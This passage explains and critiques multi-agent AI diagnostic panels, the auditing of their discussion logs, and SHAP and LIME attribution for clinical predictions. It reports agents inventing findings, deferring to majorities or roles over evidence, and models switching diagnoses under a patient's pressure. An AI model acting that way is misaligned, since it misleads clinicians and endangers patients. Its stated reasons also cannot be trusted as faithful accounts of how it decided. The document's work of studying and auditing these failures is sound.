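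One language model plays all five members of the panel. "Dr. Hypothesis" keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding. "Dr. Test-Chooser" picks tests that would distinguish between them, "Dr. Challenger" looks for contradictory evidence, and "Dr. Stewardship" argues for cheaper tests. "Dr. Checklist" silently checks the panel's consistency. After each exchange, the panel asks a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

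One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had swallowed hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, focused on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. When o3 ran the panel, Dr. Hypothesis suggested in the first round that the patient might have been exposed to a poison in the hospital. The panel asked about hand sanitiser, the patient admitted drinking it, and a targeted test confirmed the diagnosis. The total cost was $795.

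Microsoft published a newer version of the study in *Science* on 22 October 2026 and announced it in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the results were:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with reference materials | Physicians without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 complex journal cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

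On a second set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. The physicians worked alone, although specialists or teams would normally handle cases as hard as those in the journal.

These scores depend on the final diagnosis and the tests ordered, not on the explanation, so a panel that wrote nonsense between requests would score just as well if it ordered the same tests and named the same disease. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that one of the researchers told Reuters the evaluation also measures "how judiciously and carefully it goes through a diagnostic work-up". That describes the system's choice of tests, but it does not establish whether the panel's stated reasons produced those choices or whether a doctor who read them would make better decisions. The planned hospital study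 with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston will also test the system's conclusions, by comparing its assessments with those of physicians.

### The case for keeping the discussion

The hand sanitiser case shows why developers describe these systems as transparent. A reader of the panel's messages can see that it considered a poison before it ordered any tests, and find the message that introduced the idea. If the final diagnosis had been wrong, an investigator could look for the point where the panel dropped the right one, which they couldn't do with only a single polished paragraph.

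A record of disagreement also helps a doctor who has her own suspicion. If she is worried about the woman's heart, she can check the cardiologist agent's output and find its request for a troponin test. Without the discussion, she wouldn't know whether the system had considered a heart attack.

In MAI-DxO, the record of what the panel did is stronger evidence than the panel's commentary. The stated reason for a brain scan may not have influenced the decision to order it, but the panel did request the scan and receive a result. An auditor can list what the panel knew at each request and judge whether the next test made sense. A system that reads a complete case and then debates it leaves no such record, because its agents take no actions between reading the case and answering.

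### Why more messages may explain no more

The transcript offers limited transparency because an agent's message, like any other chain of thought, may not reflect how it reached its answer. The cardiologist agent cited the fever, but it might equally have changed its answer because two other agents disagreed with it. Nori and colleagues read a variety of cases in which the panel and o3 disagreed, and credited many of the panel's changes of direction to Dr. Hypothesis and Dr. Challenger, but reading the cases cannot establish that these agents caused the changes. A direct test would be to remove Dr. Challenger, rerun the same cases several times and check whether the panel still changed direction.

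Giving one model several job titles also does not make its answers independent. Suppose three doctors each misdiagnose 20% of patients and make their errors independently. The majority will be wrong for only 10.4% of patients. If one model plays all three doctors and makes the same mistake each time, the majority is still wrong for 20%, although the transcript shows three specialists in agreement. Real systems fall between these extremes, because a different role or a random variation in the text can change an answer. ReConcile uses models from different companies, which should reduce shared errors, but models trained on similar text may still make some of the same mistakes.

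Developers can give the roles different information as well as different titles. *Multi-Agent Medical Decision Consensus Matrix System* (Han, Gao and colleagues, 2025) simulates a cancer team of seven, including a radiologist, a nurse and a patient advocate. All seven run on Qwen-2.5-72B, but each has its own instructions, document collection and scoring formula. The oncologist's formula for rating a treatment weights efficacy at 60%, survival at 30% and low toxicity at 10%, while the radiologist's uses imaging support, anatomical fit and ease of monitoring. A disagreement between the two may therefore reflect the weights that the developers chose. A clinician can read those weights and object to them, which she can't do with a model's parameters, but the scores that go into the formulas are harder to check.

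### Testing findings inside the discussion

In *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), You, Chen and colleagues object that earlier panels argue over a fixed set of findings without testing how much each one matters. In their own system, modelled on a teaching exercise for doctors, each specialist agent asks what would happen to a diagnosis if a finding were absent or different.

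The agent edits the case, and the software compares the probability of the diagnosis before and after. You and colleagues call the difference the *Counterfactual Probability Gap*:

gap = probability with the original case − probability with the edited case

Suppose the model gives the woman a 70% probability of sepsis and a 20% probability of a heart attack. When an agent changes her temperature to 36.8 °C, the probability of sepsis falls to 50% and that of a heart attack rises to 35%. The gap is 20 points for sepsis and −15 for a heart attack, so the fever supports sepsis and counts against a heart attack. The agents receive these results during their debate, and a judge agent settles any remaining disagreement.

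This improves on asking an agent for its reasons, because the gap comes from changing the case itself. It is also more sensitive than removal tests that count only changed answers, since it detects the fever's effect even though sepsis remains the top diagnosis. But like those tests, it can understate a finding's effect when other findings support the same diagnosis. The gap also measures how one finding affects a probability, and the judge may decide on other grounds.

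You et al. examined discussions between agents running on one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, using three sets of cases. The agents reached consensus in 64% to 77% of cases across the sets. They corrected wrong first diagnoses more often than they changed right ones to wrong ones. They made such corrections in 32.3% of cases in a set of common abdominal emergencies and in about 12% of cases in the other two sets.

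Two physicians, both co-authors of the paper, also judged the system's written reasoning to be more factually accurate, more logical and more trustworthy than an ordinary chain of thought. Their ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Putting a number on agreement

Han and colleagues tackle a different problem, which is that "the team agreed" can mean anything from unanimity to a narrow majority. Each of their seven agents scores seven treatment options, from surgery to watchful waiting. The software turns the scores into rankings and calculates *Kendall's W*, a standard measure of agreement between rankings:

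W = 12*S* / (*N*²(*K*³ − *K*))

*N* is the number of agents and *K* the number of options. To get *S*, the software adds up the ranks each option received, subtracts the average total from each option's total, squares the differences and sums them. *W* is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if there is no agreement. When *W* is 0.7 or lower, the software tells the agents furthest from the group to reconsider, for up to three rounds.

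A small example with the sepsis patient exposes a difficulty:

| Agent | Antibiotics and a scan | Immediate surgery | Wait and watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care doctor | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Cardiologist | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Surgeon | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| Total of ranks | 4 | 5 | 9 |

The average total is 6, so *S* is 4 + 1 + 9 = 14, and *W* is 12 × 14 / (9 × 24) = 0.78. That passes the threshold even though the surgeon wants to operate now and the others don't. *W* is high because all three rank waiting last, so a doctor needs to see their first choices as well as the score.

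The weighting of opinions is more troubling, because an agent that identifies more dangers has less influence on the final choice. Han and colleagues multiply each agent's scores by its confidence, then reduce them according to the number of concerns it has documented. They intend the reduction to dampen opinions with serious reservations. An agent with three concerns has only 42% of the weight of an equally confident agent with none. This effect does not show up in W, because multiplying all of one agent's scores by the same number leaves its ranking unchanged.

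Han and colleagues report consensus in 89.3% of cases and an average W of 0.823. The software asks dissenters to reconsider, which may account for part of that agreement. The score would be more informative if the record also gave W from before anyone had to reconsider. The system averaged 87.5% accuracy on five question sets, compared with 83.8% for the best rival system, but these sets, which include MedQA and similar tests, do not show how well it chooses cancer treatments. For every recommendation, the system must also cite guidelines or research, which a doctor can look up.

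### Discussion against one model or a simple vote

A discussion uses far more computing than a single answer. Four agents that each give an opinion and revise it twice need 12 calls to the model, plus one for the synthesis. The fair comparison is to ask the same model 13 times separately and take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. If the vote does as well as the discussion, exchanging arguments has not improved accuracy.

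Many published gains do not meet that standard. The counterfactual system had the highest average accuracy for all seven models that You and colleagues tested. It raised Llama-3.1-8B by 13.2 points over an ordinary chain of thought, to 39.0%, and another small model by only 2.2 points. But the self-consistency baseline used only three answers per case, while a panel that edits and debates a case needs many more calls. Discussion also wasn't always the better method. On a set of emergency-room cases with broadly worded diagnoses, Google's small medgemma model scored 22.5% with discussion and 26.7% with a single prompt containing five worked examples. The examples probably taught it how specific its answers needed to be, which a panel can't work out through discussion.

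Broader comparisons are less favourable to discussion. *MedAgentBoard* (2025), a benchmark, found that medical agent systems did not consistently beat a strong single model on written medical questions. *Debate or Vote* (2025), which covered mostly non-medical tasks, found that majority voting accounted for most of the gains that others had credited to debate. Wang and Yang do report that MediHive beat both single models and centrally managed panels, scoring 84.3% on MedQA and 78.4% on PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts. (Their introduction reverses the two figures.) But ChatGPT-5 alone scored 91% on the 100 MedQA questions that Afolabi and colleagues used, so a hospital might gain more from a better model than from a panel.

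The Microsoft results point the same way on accuracy. MAI-DxO improved a range of models by 11 points on average in the 2025 study, but the stronger ones gained less:

| System, all using o3 | Accuracy | Average cost of tests per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels and a final choice | 85.5% | $7,184 |

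The 3.3-point gain for the panel without a budget was not statistically significant. The gain for several panels was significant, but several separate runs of plain o3 with the same final step might also have produced a gain. In the 2026 study, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 produced the best results, and much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, according to Sizov's Ukrainian news report *Microsoft Says Its AI Outperforms Doctors in Complex Cases* (2026). Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that the panel's gains were also limited in emergencies.

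The savings on tests are the better argument for MAI-DxO. When given a budget, the panel matched o3's accuracy for less than a third of the test costs. Computing cost about 15 cents per case, so making thirteen model calls instead of one hardly matters if they avoid an unnecessary brain scan.

Even so, the discussion may not have caused the improvement. When o3 worked alone, it had only a few lines of instructions, which were to order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, with no mention of cost. The panel had instructions to track competing diagnoses, look for contradictory evidence and avoid expensive tests. Testing a single prompt with the same advice but no invented doctors would separate the effect of the advice from that of the discussion.

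## Auditing the record of a multi-agent discussion

A transcript can show three specialists weighing a case even if the answer came from the first opinion or a majority vote. An auditor can look for this by tracing facts, changes of opinion and disagreements from the first message to the last. This requires the full discussion log, but no access to the model's parameters.

### Following one case through the record

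In the invented discussion of the woman with suspected sepsis, the surgeon and intensive-care agents suspected it from the start, and the cardiologist agent dropped its diagnosis of a heart attack. Suppose a fourth agent then writes a summary for the doctor on call.

The log must contain every prompt as well as every reply, because the prompts show what each agent had read. If the cardiologist agent's first prompt already included the other two opinions, its first opinion was not independent, and an auditor could not tell this from the replies alone.

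Two clinicians next list the key facts, working from the patient's notes and not from the discussion, so that the list can include facts every agent overlooked. Here they agree on eight:

| Key fact | Last stage that mentions it | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Bowel surgery two days ago | Summary | Yes |
| Temperature 38.4 °C | Summary | Yes |
| Systolic blood pressure 92 | Summary | Yes |
| Lactate 3.1 mmol/L | Summary | Yes |
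| Pulse 118 | First opinions | No |
| Breathing rate 24 | First opinions | No |
| New confusion | First opinions | No |
| Nobody has measured her troponin | Exchange | No |

Four of the eight facts survive, a loss of 50%. This percentage gives every fact equal weight, but the pulse adds little to a diagnosis that the blood pressure and lactate already support. The missing troponin test matters more because the doctor could act on it. The auditor should mark which lost facts could change the diagnosis or the next step.

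For each change of opinion, the auditor records the old answer, the new answer, the stated reason and what the agent read between the two answers. The cardiologist agent gave the fever as its reason, but the fever was already in the notes when the agent first chose a heart attack. Before changing its answer, the agent read an argument about the fever and learned that both colleagues favoured sepsis.

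Finally, the auditor lists the conflicts, meaning claims that cannot both be right, and checks whether the agents later addressed each one. The agents discussed whether this was sepsis or a heart attack, though not whether she might have both. Suppose they also disagreed about treatment. The intensive-care agent wanted to give fluids quickly, but the cardiologist warned that this could harm her if her heart was failing. If no agent answers the warning and the summary still recommends fluids, the unresolved conflict affects what the doctor does next.

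Sepsis may still be the right diagnosis, but the doctor now knows that the group agreed without ordering a relevant test or answering an objection to the treatment.

### The first MedAgentAudit study

*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedAgentAudit, an automated version of this kind of audit. The first version, from October 2025, covers 3,600 logs from six systems answering six sets of medical questions, three of them with images. Four of the systems are MedAgents, MDAgents, ReConcile and MAC. The other two are ColaCare, in which a lead agent merges the opinions of specialist agents, and HealthcareAgent, in which safety reviewers check one agent's analysis.

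A language model audited the record. It marked the key facts among those the agents had cited and tracked them through the discussion. It rated the quality of each argument before the final decision, to check whether the answer followed the best argument or the most votes. It also listed contradictions and judged whether later messages addressed them. The agents had to report whether they had changed their answers and, if so, whether they did so because of evidence or the consensus.

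In 68.6% of the cases that ended with a correct answer, every agent had been right at the start. The discussion cannot have supplied those answers, although it could have led the agents away from them. This is the most reliable result in the first version because it requires only comparing the agents' first answers with the answer key.

The systems lost between 11% and 63% of the key facts before reaching a conclusion. Zhu and colleagues also found that wrong majorities overruled minorities that were correct, and that systems counted votes instead of weighing evidence and left conflicts unresolved.

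These results depend more heavily on the auditor, a language model related to the agents that may have tended to miss the same things they did. It chose the key facts from the agents' own messages, so a clue that every agent missed could never count as lost. Its instructions also were to treat any point of contention as key, which could make a discussion with more disagreement appear to lose more key facts.

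The figures for successful dissent are inconsistent. According to the text, a correct minority persuaded the group in about 10% of cases, but the overall table gives roughly 0.4% to 2.3%. Different denominators might explain the gap. Successful dissent was uncommon on either figure, but a developer trying to improve the rate would need to know which one to use as the baseline.

A measure called "priority mismatch" has a worse problem, because it can count a correct answer as a failure when a patient needs no urgent action. The auditor rated how urgently each argument called for action, and any rating below the top level counted as a mismatch. One question describes a harmless cyst on the cervix, and an agent that correctly recommended doing nothing would have failed this measure.

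The audit also interfered with the discussions. Asking an agent whether it is following the consensus may change what it does. Zhu and colleagues inserted the conflicts they had detected into later prompts, so the agents may have addressed some that they would otherwise have ignored. An agent's report that evidence changed its answer is also text generated by the same model, so it is not independent evidence of why the answer changed.

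### The larger revision

The revised version, from 2026, fixes several of these problems. It drops the key-fact count and the urgency measure, and its auditor leaves the discussions alone. Zhu and colleagues ran 14,400 cases with newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash, and looked for ten kinds of failure. For each kind, three doctors independently reviewed 20 steps that the auditor had flagged and 20 that it had not. The table gives eight of the ten:

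| Failure | Share of audited discussions | Flags that most doctors confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| An agent repeats earlier views and adds nothing | 98.4% | 17 of 20 |
| A specialist agent gives only generic medicine | 42.7% | 12 of 20 |
| The deciding agent trusts a role instead of checking the case | 28.8% | 13 of 20 |
| The deciding agent reverses itself without new information | 18.5% | 16 of 20 |
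| An agent reports a finding that is not in the case | 16.6% | 13 of 20 |
| An agent ignores a contradiction in earlier messages | 9.3% | 14 of 20 |
| The deciding agent overlooks incompatible reasons for one answer | 5.5% | 17 of 20 |
| A wrong majority overrides a correct minority | 5.1% | 14 of 20 |

Across all ten kinds of failure, the doctors confirmed 152 of 200 flags, so about a quarter were false alarms and several of the percentages are probably too high. The auditor appeared to miss few failures, since the doctors found only six among the 200 unflagged steps. But for the rarer failures, unflagged steps vastly outnumber flagged ones in a full set of logs, so even a small share of misses among them would mean many undetected failures.

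The 98.4% figure overstates the problem, because one repetitive message is enough to count a whole discussion, and an agent with nothing to add about an easy question also fails. The figure does show that a specialist who agrees seldom provides a second check. In one case, the question was whether ultrasound before the puncture helps doctors place a line in a neck vein. The source study found no benefit in 188 of 240 patients, so the correct answer was "maybe". Three agents answered "yes" because of the other 52 patients. A radiology agent then reviewed their work and agreed, citing the same 52.

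An invented finding can spread in the same way. In a question about a photograph of a skull bone, one agent chose the right answer but mistook the white specimen label for a surgical clamp. The agents then built on the idea that the picture showed an operation, and unanimously chose the wrong answer. An auditor who compared only the answers would have seen an agent change from right to wrong without learning why. With the transcript, the auditor can find the mention of a clamp and check it against the photograph.

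The category of trusting a role is less clear-cut, and the doctors often disagreed about it. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a baby who fell ill after starting solid food. Three specialist agents blamed lactose in the baby food, and the lead agent accepted this because all three agreed. The correct diagnosis was an inability to digest fructose. The lead agent did rely on the specialists, but it had no competing opinion to consider, so this is as much a shared mistake as deference to their role.

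#### Most discussions end almost at once

Multi-agent systems often produce little discussion to record. MDAgents used a team of agents for only 476 of 2,395 questions and a single agent for the rest. MAC went beyond its first round in 235 of 2,395 cases. A hospital that buys a multi-agent system for its transcripts should check how many of its own cases would produce more than matching first opinions.

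The lead agent relied on roles in 35% of first-round summaries, 63% in the second round and 69% in the third. It overlooked incompatible reasons in 3%, 53% and 70%, respectively. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as the failure growing stronger as the discussion continues. But these systems normally stop once the agents agree, so there were 4,802 summaries from the first round, 310 from the second and 96 from the third. The later rounds therefore consist mostly of disputed cases, which contain far more contradictions to overlook. Separating the effect of extra rounds from the difficulty of the cases would require comparing the later summaries with the first-round summaries of the same cases.

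Further discussion did sometimes help. Asked whether it is harder to insert a breathing tube in a helicopter, an agent first answered "no" because the success rates did not differ significantly. On review, it changed to the correct "yes", pointing out that 30 attempts were too few to dismiss two tubes placed in the gullet, and that speed matters as well as success. Incompatible reasons were also overlooked only 10% of the time in the second round's final decisions, compared with 53% in the summaries, although the two figures come from partly different sets of cases.

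Overall, the discussions made little difference to accuracy. In the pooled published results for all six question sets, a single model answered 73.7% of questions correctly. Five of the six multi-agent systems scored between 73.3% and 74.3%, and the sixth, HealthcareAgent, scored 70.2%. One would expect this if most answers were settled before the discussion began.

#### How many errors come from lost dissent

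In one case, a radiology agent correctly identified the fluid-filled spaces in a patient's brain as enlarged, but a cardiology agent and an internal medicine agent classified them as normal. The lead agent noted that imaging expertise was relevant, then adopted the majority's answer.

The 5.1% in the table understates how much such cases matter, because its denominator includes discussions in which nobody disagreed or the group was right. ColaCare, HealthcareAgent, MAC and MedAgents together gave 2,585 wrong answers, and the auditor flagged an overridden correct minority in 481 cases, about 19% of that number. Since doctors confirmed only 14 of the 20 flags they checked, the true share may be closer to 13%. In most of the other errors, there was probably no correct minority to override.

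### Persuasion or conformity

The cardiologist agent may have changed its answer because it heard a good argument, or merely because the others disagreed with it, which would be conformity. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a guide that is not specific to medicine, recommends comparing how agents behave alone and in a group. It also suggests counting how often agents abandon a correct answer when the majority is wrong, and how many opponents it takes to make them switch.

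Language models can change their answers under pressure without new evidence. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tested models on diagnosing cases while a patient pressed a mistaken belief for three turns. The models switched their leading diagnosis to the patient's belief in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when that belief resembled the correct diagnosis. GPT-5.6 Luna adopted such a belief in only 15.7% of conversations but changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5%, mostly to one the patient had not suggested. Some of these changes may be ordinary instability, but an auditor who counts only moves towards the majority would miss such shifts.

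That experiment involved a patient and one model, so the rates may not apply to a panel of agents. A developer can test a panel directly by rerunning the moment at which an agent changed its answer, with different parts of the discussion removed. Suppose the cardiologist agent revises its opinion 20 times under each of these conditions:

| What the agent reads besides the notes and its own first opinion | Chooses sepsis |
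|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 of 20 |
| The argument about the fever, without names or votes | 8 of 20 |
| The news that two colleagues chose sepsis, without their arguments | 16 of 20 |
| The full discussion | 17 of 20 |

In these invented results, the votes influence the agent more than the argument does, although the agent's message mentions only the fever. If the middle two results were swapped, the stated reason would be much more credible. The first row shows how often the agent would change its answer anyway.

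Following a majority can be reasonable. A good cardiologist would take into account the agreement of two colleagues who had examined the patient independently, but copies of one model are not independent in that way.

The group of agents may also treat patients differently depending on their demographic category. *Multi-Turn LLM Systems for Diagnostic Decision-Making* reports tests in AgentClinic, a simulated clinic, in which such biases emerged over several turns. The results also varied with the agents' roles and the rules of their exchange. An auditor could not detect this kind of bias from a single transcript, because each message may seem reasonable for that patient. The auditor has to rerun the same case several times, changing only the patient's sex or ethnic group.

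### Remedies

Making one agent argue against the group, as Dr. Challenger does in Microsoft's panel, can counter premature agreement. A developer can measure the effect by rerunning the same cases without the dissenter and counting both the answers it corrects and the right answers it changes to wrong ones.

An audit of a dissenting agent needs to count both the wrong answers the group corrects and the right answers it abandons, because most unanimous answers are right. Suppose that in 100 cases the agents agree on the right answer 75 times, agree on a wrong one 15 times and disagree 10 times. A dissenter then challenges the 90 unanimous answers. If the group corrects 20% of the wrong ones and abandons 5% of the right ones, it gains three correct answers and loses almost four. Accuracy falls even though the group is four times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one.

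An agent instructed to object also makes the transcript harder to interpret. It will object to good diagnoses too, so the doctor cannot take its objection as a sign of the model's uncertainty about the case. She can still check the content of the objection, as with the missing troponin test.

Developers can reduce the pressure to conform by collecting every agent's first opinion before sharing any of them, as MediHive does. They could also withhold names and vote counts during the exchange, so that agents respond only to arguments. The rerun test above would show whether this makes a difference in a given system. Neither change helps when all agents begin with the same error.

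When agents share an error, they need to go back to the patient's record. Zhu and colleagues advise clinicians to compare each stated finding with the original notes or image before considering the conclusion, and to correct any false findings and rerun the discussion. Software could help by checking every number in the transcript against the laboratory system, but it could not easily tell a specimen label from a clamp in an image.

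Changing the model may help more than changing the discussion. On text questions, the auditor found that the lead agent relied on roles in 2.3% of first-round summaries by GPT-5.2 and 29.2% of those by Qwen-3, a small open model. At least one agent invented a finding in 1.1% of GPT-5.2's text cases and 13.6% of Qwen-3's. With images, however, GPT-5.2, the stronger model, relied on roles in 37.2% of first-round summaries. A hospital that plans to use a panel for scans can't assume that good results on text will carry over.

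Zhu and colleagues also want the screen to show the votes, the dissenting reasons, the changes between rounds and any unresolved contradictions. This would have helped in an esophageal cancer case in which three agents chose the same answer using incompatible rules for classifying lymph nodes, and the lead agent dismissed the conflict as a difference in terminology. But a doctor with two minutes cannot read all this for every patient. For the woman with suspected sepsis, two lines above the summary would be enough: "Troponin not measured" and "Warning about fluids not answered".

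### What the record establishes

With a complete log, an auditor can establish that the agents formed their first opinions separately, that a fact was lost at a particular stage, or that the software followed its own voting rule. The auditor can also rule out some explanations. For example, a wrong majority cannot have suppressed the right diagnosis if no message contains it, and the discussion did not produce the answer if all the agents were right at the start.

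The log does not show why any one model wrote what it did. Two agents that agree may have taken the same shortcut or reached the answer in different ways, as the low overlap between models' cited reasons suggested. The rerun test shows which messages affected an agent's answer, but not how the model turned them into a diagnosis. The doctor on call can therefore rely on the record to show that the group never dealt with the warning about fluids, but she should not treat it as a cardiologist's opinion that the woman's heart is sound.

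## Computing an attribution for a clinical prediction

Each feature's score on the sepsis screen depends on choices that someone made before the calculation, even though the list looks as objective as a set of lab results. A small invented model illustrates the arithmetic. It uses only three facts about the woman with suspected sepsis: her raised lactate (L), low systolic blood pressure (B) and age (A). It estimates her risk of sepsis at 55%, compared with 5% for a reference patient aged 40 with normal lactate and blood pressure. The attribution has to divide the 50-point difference among the three features.

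### Shapley values

A feature is "present" when the model receives the woman's own value, and "absent" when it receives the reference patient's value instead. Three features make eight combinations:

| Values taken from the woman | Model's output |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| L | 15% |
| B | 15% |
| A | 10% |
| L and B | 45% |
| L and A | 20% |
| B and A | 20% |
| All three | 55% |

Suppose the software starts with the reference patient and switches to the woman's values one at a time. Lactate adds 10 points if it comes first, but 30 if it comes straight after blood pressure. The Shapley value settles this by averaging over every possible order:

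| Order | Lactate adds | Blood pressure adds | Age adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, B, A | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| L, A, B | 10 | 35 | 5 |
| B, L, A | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| B, A, L | 35 | 10 | 5 |
| A, L, B | 10 | 35 | 5 |
| A, B, L | 35 | 10 | 5 |
| **Average** | **21.7** | **21.7** | **6.7** |

Apart from rounding, the averages add up to 50. The general formula gives the same result without listing the orders:

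φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here φᵢ is the score of feature *i*, *n* is the number of features, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the features in group *S* are present. The sum runs over every group *S* that leaves out *i*, including the empty one. The first bracket is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*, and the second is what *i* adds to *S*. For lactate, the sum is 10/3 + 30/6 + 10/6 + 35/3 = 21.7.

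Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP to estimate Shapley values for machine-learning models. They proved that, among methods that give each feature one score and add the scores up, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores must account for the whole output, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. But the proof applies only once *v* has been chosen. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, argue that the choice of *v* is often the most consequential one because it determines what "absent" means.

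The number of combinations doubles with each added feature, so a model with 25 features has about 33.5 million. Kernel SHAP, which works for any model, runs the model on a sample of them and estimates the rest. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute exact values for models built from them, such as the sepsis alert.

### What the list of scores hides

In the small model, an abnormal lactate or blood pressure adds 10 points on its own, but the two together add 40. Half of those 40 points appear only when both are abnormal. The doctor sees a score of 21.7 for each finding, just as she would if each added 21.7 points regardless of the other.

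This matters if a finding turns out to be wrong. Suppose the laboratory mixed up two samples and the woman's lactate is normal. With the corrected value, the model's output is 20%, because the low blood pressure counts for much less without the raised lactate. Subtracting lactate's score of 21.7 from the original 55% would suggest a risk of about 33%, so the doctor should rerun the model instead.

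Some methods also score pairs of features. Sarpong and Commey describe one, the Shapley-Taylor index. In this example, it gives 10 points to lactate, 10 to blood pressure and 5 to age, plus 21.7 to lactate and blood pressure as a pair and 1.7 to each of the other two pairs. These scores describe the model better, but 25 features form 300 pairs, so a ward screen could show only those with the largest scores.

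### What "absent" means for a patient

Most models can't run if an input such as lactate is left blank, so the attribution software has to fill in a value. The choice of value can change the attribution scores as much as a change in the patient would.

Suppose the reference patient is still 40 with a normal lactate, but has the same low blood pressure as the woman. The model gives this patient 15%, which leaves 40 points to explain. Blood pressure scores zero because both patients have the same value. Lactate adds 30 points if it is switched before age and 35 if it is switched after, an average of 32.5.

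| Reference patient | Starting risk | Lactate | Blood pressure | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal blood pressure | 5% | 21.7 | 21.7 | 6.7 |
| Same low blood pressure | 15% | 32.5 | 0 | 7.5 |

Both rows are correct, and the woman, the model and the 55% risk are the same in each. One row shows why her risk is higher than that of a patient with normal blood pressure, and the other shows why it is higher than that of a patient whose blood pressure is as low as hers. A doctor who read "blood pressure: 0" without knowing the reference might conclude that the model ignores blood pressure.

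Some software uses zero for every absent feature, which can be arbitrary. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a simple model that uses height, weight and sex. The same man gets a score of 0 for being male if men are coded as 0 in the data, and −10 if men are coded as 1.

Averaging over many real patients avoids picking a single reference, but someone still has to choose which patients to include. For the doctor on call, the best comparison is probably the other patients on the surgical ward, because she is deciding whom to see first. If the vendor compares the woman with everyone in its training data, including healthy people at routine check-ups, much of the list may explain only why she is sicker than those healthy people.

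#### Measurements that move together

Even with a suitable group, there are two common ways to fill in an absent value. The *marginal* method takes it from randomly chosen patients and ignores the woman's known values. It can therefore combine her systolic pressure of 92 with someone else's diastolic pressure of 110, which is impossible because diastolic pressure is by definition the lower of the two. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) notes more generally that some of these combinations may be physically impossible. The model was not trained on such patients, so its output for them may mean little, but it still counts towards the scores.

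The *conditional* method takes the absent value from patients who resemble the woman in the features that are present. The combinations are realistic, but a feature the model never uses can receive credit. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) demonstrates this with two linked features, and the same can happen with lactate and breathing rate.

Suppose a model uses only lactate and predicts a risk of 60% if lactate is raised and 10% if it is normal. Half of all patients have a raised lactate, but 90% of those who are breathing fast do. The woman has a raised lactate and is breathing fast.

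| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Average output with neither value known | 35% | 35% |
| Average output with only her breathing rate known | 35% | 55% |
| Output with her lactate known | 60% | 60% |
| **Score for lactate** | **25** | **15** |
| **Score for breathing rate** | **0** | **10** |

The conditional method gives breathing rate 10 points, although the model does not use it, because breathing rate helps to predict the lactate. Chen and colleagues cite an example from real data, a model for predicting death that did not use body mass index. The conditional method still rated body mass index as important because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use.

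Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional scores should depend on the purpose. Marginal scores suit the doctor at the bedside, because conditional scores would lead the doctor to believe wrongly that the software had used the breathing rate. Conditional scores can help a safety committee that suspects the model of using a proxy for race, because race may receive credit even after the developer has removed it from the inputs. That credit would show only that race is correlated with something the model uses, so the committee would still have to find out what.

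A hospital cannot tell from the name "SHAP" whether the vendor used the conditional or the marginal method. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional method, then suggested treating features as independent to make the calculation easier, which turns it into the marginal method. TreeSHAP comes in both forms. A vendor that displays SHAP scores should state which method it used and who is in the comparison group.

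### LIME

LIME replaces the model with a much simpler formula that is meant to be accurate only for cases close to this patient's. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words in a note or patches of similar pixels in a scan.
2. Make many copies of the input with randomly chosen parts removed. In a scan, the software paints the removed patches grey.
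3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
5. Fit a formula that adds up one score per part, and keep only a handful of parts so that a person can read the result.

"Why Should I Trust You?" illustrates LIME with a model that predicts a patient has flu. LIME lists "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for flu and "no fatigue" as evidence against it.

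The scores depend on how quickly the weight falls as copies become less like the original. If the copies are the eight combinations from the sepsis example and each replaced value halves a copy's weight, the best-fitting formula gives 25.6 points each to lactate and blood pressure and 7.2 to age. If all copies count equally, the scores are 21.3, 21.3 and 6.3. Neither set adds up to 50 points. The two formulas estimate the woman's risk at 51.5% and 47.5%, but the model's output is 55%. Lundberg and Lee found a weighting that makes this kind of formula return the Shapley values exactly, and Kernel SHAP uses it.

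A formula that only adds scores can't reproduce a model whose output changes abruptly near the patient's values. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring how well the formula fits the copies. A vendor could report that measurement next to the scores. The choice of parts can also hide what the model uses. For example, they note that no set of patches can explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro", because the whole picture is sepia. An X-ray model could have the same problem. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes pneumonia models that relied on signs of a portable X-ray machine. If such a sign were the contrast of the whole image, greying out patches would be a poor way to find it.

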